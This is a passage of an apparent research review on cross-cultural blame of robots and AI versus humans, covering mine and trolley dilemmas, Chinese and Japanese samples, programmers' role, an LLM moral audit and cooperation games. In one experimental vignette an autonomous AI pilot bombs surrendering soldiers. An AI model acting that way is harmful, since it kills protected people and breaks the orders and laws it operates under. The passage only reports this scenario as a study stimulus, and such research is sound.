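For a severe accident, with maximum harm and no intention, the predicted wrongness is 0.37 for the human, 0.41 for the machine with high agency and 0.58 for the machine with low agency. People gave the outcome more weight when judging the low-agency machine, and judged the high-agency machine much like a human. Describing the machine as able to feel had no reliable effect.

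This may not explain the asymmetry in the mine, even though a greater focus on outcomes would make four deaths from inaction count more heavily against a robot than against a human. The equations don't extend well to a deliberate choice, because participants saw most of the behaviour Zhang and colleagues described as fairly unintentional, with a median intention rating of 0.2. When intention is at its maximum, harm has a weight of 0.43 for the human and 0.38 for the machine with low agency, so the extra focus on outcomes disappears. The study also measured wrongness, not blame, and, as they acknowledge, all their situations involved an agent doing something, so the results don't show how people judge a machine that refrains.

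Beliefs about robots in the 2021 study don't fit either explanation well. Japanese participants thought robots had more agency and more capacity to feel than Americans did. If perceived agency makes people judge a machine more like a human, the asymmetry should have been smaller in Japan. Seeing robots as more able to feel should also have made it easier for Japanese participants to imagine the robot's position and sympathise with it. The estimated asymmetry was larger in Japan, but this is only weak evidence against the two explanations, because the difference between the countries was not significant and Japanese participants still rated robots' capacity to feel as low.

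A better test would compare people within each country, to see whether those who think robots have more agency or feeling show a smaller gap in blame. Komatsu and colleagues collected the ratings needed for this comparison but do not report it. They instead suggest that future studies test whether a robot can change how much people blame it by explaining its decision. If people blame the robot more because they can't understand why it didn't act, a good explanation should reduce the gap.

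## Does the pattern hold elsewhere, and what does it mean for robots used in several countries?

The asymmetry also seems to hold for trolley cases in China, but not for every situation in which a machine causes deaths. When an AI pilot commits a war crime, for example, people hold it less responsible than a human pilot. A company that sells robots in several countries can therefore expect similar patterns of blame only in similar situations, and those patterns don't determine what a robot ought to do.

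### An AI pilot who bombs surrendering soldiers

The closest independent comparison is Kneer and Christen's *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), which covered the United States, Japan and Germany. They took their scenario from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that when an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, there may be nobody to hold responsible, because punishing a machine makes no sense and the humans involved did not control what it did.

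In the story, General Smith sends a combat aircraft to attack a factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers, killing them all. The pilot is either Woods, an experienced human, or EMEX2, an AI system that makes its own decisions. After exclusions, 103 Americans, 87 Japanese and 117 Germans rated how wrong the bombing was and how morally responsible the pilot and the general were, on scales from 1 to 7.

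| Difference in responsibility (Cohen's d) | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pilot held more responsible than AI pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| General held more responsible for sending the AI | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Participants thought the bombing about equally wrong whoever flew the plane. The average responsibility of pilot and general together also stayed about the same, as if the general took on the share that the AI did not. (In their discussion, Kneer and Christen write that people partly excuse commanders who work with an autonomous system, but their ratings show the opposite.)

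Neither difference varied significantly between countries, although the one for the pilot came close (p = .088). Because the groups were small, the results are better evidence that the differences run in the same direction in both countries than that they are the same size. By the formula used earlier for the mine data, the Japanese effect for the pilot could be anywhere from about 0.4 smaller than the American one to almost 0.8 larger.

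The results from the two countries agree again, but here people blame the human more. One likely reason is that the pilot faces no dilemma. If people blame the repairman less because they sympathise with his predicament, they have no such reason to be lenient with a pilot who bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The story also includes a general who can take some of the responsibility, whereas the mine story mentions only the agent and the miners.

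Differences in method may also matter. Kneer and Christen kept participants who think a machine cannot be responsible for anything, and those participants' low ratings would pull down the AI's average. Komatsu and colleagues excluded such participants. In the worst-case calculation that included them, the robot in the mine also received less blame than the human for acting.

The general rule in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes, seems to explain little here. It implies that people should judge a human more harshly for a deliberate atrocity and a machine more harshly for an accident. But for maximum harm and intention, the equations from Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo give a wrongness of 0.96 for a human and 0.95 for a machine with high agency, which is how the story describes EMEX2.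 This fits the equal ratings of wrongness but doesn't explain the gap in responsibility.

The experiment also gives no sign that Japanese people are generally more willing to hold machines responsible. The AI pilot's average rating was significantly above the scale's midpoint in the United States and Germany, but not in Japan.

### Trolley cases in China

*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes three experiments with 626 undergraduates at a Chinese university. In the trolley dilemma, a railway worker or an "artificial intelligence program" could divert a trolley from five people onto one. In the footbridge dilemma, the agent could save the five only by pushing someone into the trolley's path, which is hard to imagine a program doing. The table shows how many more points of blame, out of 100, the AI received than the human.

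| Experiment | Dilemma | Action | Inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (195 students) | trolley | +14.9 | +9.8 |
| 2 (194 students) | footbridge | +1.7 | −2.3 |
| 3 (236 students) | trolley | −3.3 | +10.4 |
| 3 (the same students) | footbridge | −5.1 | −2.3 |

In Experiment 1, students blamed the AI more overall (p = .001), and the gap did not depend significantly on what it had done. The researchers concluded that people object to machines making life-and-death decisions at all. The trolley results of Experiment 3 look much more like those from the mine, with extra blame for the AI only when it did nothing, but the interaction was not significant.

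In both Chinese experiments, people blamed the machine about 10 points more than the human for inaction, close to the 8 or 9 points in the 2021 study. A rough calculation from the reported standard errors gives a combined p-value of about .01 for this difference. For action, the machine received much more blame than the human in one experiment and slightly less in the other. The Chinese data therefore support the claim that machines get extra blame for inaction better than the claim that they get it only for inaction.

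The footbridge results fit an American study in which Scheutz and Malle found no asymmetry after rewriting the mine story so that the single miner's death slowed the train. In both stories the agent uses the victim as a means of saving the others, so the asymmetry may be limited to deaths that are a side effect. This is a guess, because pushing someone also differs from flipping a switch in other ways.

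Chinese students in Experiment 3 also rated the AI's behaviour in the trolley dilemma as less permissible than the human's (50.0 against 58.6, p = .01), whereas Japanese participants were more permissive of the robot. The questions differed, because the students rated what the agent had already done, and Experiment 1 found no such gap between the AI and the human. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that Japan represents East Asia as a whole.

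In *Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas*, a study also done in China, Chu and Liu (2023) asked separately what humans and robots should do and how moral their decisions were. Participants wanted both agents to divert the trolley, but in the footbridge dilemma more thought a robot should act than thought a human should. This gives some support to Komatsu and colleagues' explanation of their Japanese results, that harder dilemmas bring out different norms for robots.

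Chu and Liu also found that participants judged a decision more moral the more they had wanted it, for humans and robots alike. They contrast this with earlier work in which people applied the same norms to both agents but judged them differently. However, Chu and Liu measured the morality of decisions, not blame. American studies have found the asymmetry less consistently in judgments of wrongness than in blame. It appeared in both in 2015, but only in blame in 2016.

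### When the kind of agent matters less

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) provides more direct evidence against a general tendency to blame machines differently. Its three studies, with 628 participants, used stories about harmful outcomes in driving, medicine and war. In each story, a human and a machine acted independently, and both contributed to the harm. Participants blamed an agent more if it had violated a norm, and this effect did not differ between machines and humans. In the third study, blaming one agent more went with blaming the other less.

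This is hard to reconcile with the mine dilemma if only norms matter, because Americans apply much the same norms to the robot and the repairman but still tend to blame them differently. The two sets of results are compatible if the kind of agent matters mainly when the right decision is in dispute. An agent that has plainly broken a rule has little excuse, but in the mine dilemma people can find reasons for either decision, and they may find them more easily for a human.

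Another limit of the mine experiments is that they always pair saving more people with acting and saving fewer with doing nothing. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) separated the number of people saved from the choice to act in *Innocence over utilitarianism*, which reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants in total. Two drunken motorboaters crash into a fisherman's boat, and everyone falls into the water. A human or robot lifeguard has time to rescue either the pair or the fisherman, and cannot choose to do nothing.

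In the first experiment, the 216 Finnish-speaking participants approved of the robot about one point less on a seven-point scale when it saved the two culpable people than when it saved the innocent one. For the human lifeguard, the difference was small and not significant. In later experiments, the fisherman was the drunk one, so saving him meant abandoning two innocent people. Participants found this about 0.7 points less acceptable from a robot than from a human, in both an English-speaking sample of 912 and a Czech sample of 811.

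People can therefore judge a robot more harshly than a human for rescuing someone, as well as for holding back. They also don't always want it to save the larger number of people. The effect is not entirely dependable. One experiment, in which the lifeguard chose between one culpable and one innocent person, found no overall difference in how people judged robots and humans.

Sundvall and colleagues also suggest another reason for the asymmetry in the mine. When a robot does nothing in an emergency, people may wonder why anyone gave it the job. On this explanation, the robot gets extra blame because it seems useless, rather than because people sympathise with the repairman. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by varying whether the robot's job includes handling emergencies.

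The direction can even reverse within a dilemma. In the experiments in *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, a pilot has orders to launch a missile strike that could kill bystanders. Sundvall and colleagues summarise the results as showing that participants blamed a human more than an AI for disobeying. This may be because people expect obedience from a soldier more than from a machine.

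### What changes when people think of the programmers

The mine story does not mention who built the robot, but people would soon ask after a real accident. Chen and Xie tested whether this information matters by dividing their American participants into four equal groups. One group judged the repairman, another judged the robot, and a third judged the same robot after reading that the company's engineers had programmed it. The fourth judged the engineers, answering whether the engineers may, and whether they should, program the robot to redirect the train.

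| Who participants judged | Permissible to redirect the train | Should redirect the train |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Mentioning the programmers lowered by about 9 points the share of people who would permit the robot to act (p = .03). The engineers' figure was almost as low, and its differences from the robot's and the repairman's were each borderline significant. When people were asked what the agent should do, both figures were clearly below the robot's, but neither was significantly below the repairman's. A majority in every group still favoured redirecting the train.

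The figures for the programmed robot and its engineers are close, so people seem to be responding to the thought that someone planned the decision, rather than to whether they are judging the robot or the engineers. Chen and Xie offer two explanations. Programming a robot to sacrifice one person turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, which people may find worse than a single decision under pressure. Or people may object to leaving such a decision to a machine at all, and mentioning the programmers reminds them that someone chose to leave it to one.

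The experiment did not measure blame, so it does not show whether the asymmetry would persist when programmers are mentioned. It also did not specify whether the engineers had written an explicit rule or trained the robot on data, and people may judge the two cases differently.

### A rescue robot for two countries

Suppose a company sells Komatsu and colleagues' imagined rescue robot to nuclear plants in Japan and the United States. After an accident, the robot may have to choose between a badly injured worker far away and a less injured one nearby.

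The company could expect the pattern of blame to carry over partly. If the robot stood still because saving several workers would have killed one, people in both countries would probably blame it more than a human rescuer who did the same. But a rescue robot will more often have to choose whom to save first, which is more like the boat dilemma than the mine dilemma. None of the boat experiments used a Japanese sample.

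What people think a robot should be allowed to do needs local study, since Japanese participants, unlike Americans, tended to find it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one miner. People's readiness to blame a robot at all also needs local study, since it was somewhat greater in Japan. Someone who refuses to blame the robot may well blame its designers or operators instead. In the war-crime experiment, Japanese participants held the general clearly responsible whether a human or an AI flew the plane, while Americans did so only when he had sent the AI. A Japanese plant operator might likewise face blame whether it sent in a robot or a person.

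### Why the asymmetry is not an instruction to sacrifice someone

On average, participants in both 2021 experiments blamed the robot less for refraining than for intervening. A company that cared only about avoiding blame would therefore, if anything, program its robots to refrain, though the 2021 title might suggest the opposite. The asymmetry is a difference in how people blame robots and humans, but the company has to choose between two decisions by the same robot.

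Avoiding blame is also a poor guide to what is right, because blame ratings measure what participants think of a decision, and participants can be mistaken or unfair. If people blame the robot more only because they find it hard to imagine its position, that doesn't give the robot a stronger duty to kill one person to save four. An argument for or against intervening has to rest on other grounds, such as the number of lives at stake or the rights of the person who would die.

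Permissibility judgments are more relevant to design because they concern what the robot may do. But survey results such as Chen and Xie's can't settle which norms a company should follow, because that is a moral decision. The company could follow the norms people apply to a human rescuer, to a robot, or to engineers who decide in advance what a robot will do. The company is itself in the engineers' position, for which support for the sacrifice was weakest.

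### Can a robot follow local norms?

A company might instead try to make its robots follow each country's preferences. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) tested whether language models already do this when making decisions for a robot. They asked four models, in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, whom a robot should help first, and collected 57,600 decisions. In one case, a hotel robot had to evacuate either three guests or one wheelchair user.

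Their benchmark was the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. On a scale from 0 for the country with the weakest preference for saving more people to 1 for the strongest, Japan scored 0.00 and the United States 0.68. Japan's score means that its preference was the weakest among the 117 countries on the scale, not that Japanese respondents preferred to save fewer people.

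Ng and Kasneci then compared each pair of countries to see whether the model favoured an option more strongly in the country where people did. Kendall's τ summarises the result:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 would mean that the models always ranked the countries correctly. The overall value was 0.086, so they hardly tracked the differences. In nearly half of the results for choices between many and few people, a model behaved identically in all four countries. The audit also covered choices between young and old people and between people of higher and lower status. Across all three kinds of choice, the models matched the benchmark in about 31% of the English results and 17% of the Japanese ones. Much of even the English figure came from a fixed tendency to choose the larger group, the younger person or the higher-status person almost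 every time. Telling a model which country it was in did not reliably help, but adding examples of local tendencies did.

The models, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are well behind the current ones, so we can infer little from the exact rates about robots a company would build now. The benchmark is a more lasting problem because it records whom people would spare in a car crash, and Ng and Kasneci present it as a description of preferences, not a prescription. A weaker Japanese preference for saving the larger group doesn't show that a robot in Japan should leave three people behind to help one.

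### How people treat the robot

Countries may also differ in how people behave towards robots. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play one of two money games with a human or an AI, and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier study. In one game, a player whose partner had cooperated could either share the gains equally or take a larger sum and leave the partner with nothing. Americans shared with 75% of human partners but 34% of AI partners. People in Japan shared with 66% of human partners and 56% of AI partners, a difference that could be due to chance.

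People who had exploited a cooperative AI then rated their guilt from 0 to 6, averaging 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. This exploratory result involved small sums of money and only people who had chosen to exploit the AI. The contrast in behaviour was also clearer in this game than in the other one.

The finding is compatible with similar patterns of blame, because judging a machine that has done harm differs from feeling bad about harming one. It still has a practical consequence, which Karpus and colleagues illustrate with traffic, where a driver can take advantage of an automated car that gives way. A robot that always yields may get through a crowded street or a busy plant more easily in Japan than in the United States.

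### Should a robot justify its decisions?

If a robot could reduce the extra blame by explaining its decision, the reasons it gives would probably matter. A robot that says "I detected a worker on the side rail" reports what it knew, but one that says "I may not kill one person to save others" appeals to a norm that could justify its decision. Since norms differ between countries, the same justification might satisfy people in one and not in another. A fair test would have the human give the same explanation, because a good reason might lower blame for both and leave the difference between them unchanged.

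Lower blame would not show that the robot had decided well, and a company could misuse a persuasive justification. Kneer and Christen warn that people's willingness to hold machines responsible could let manufacturers and users shift blame away from themselves. A robot that defends its decision convincingly might encourage this by making the decision seem like its own, when engineers had set its priorities before the accident.
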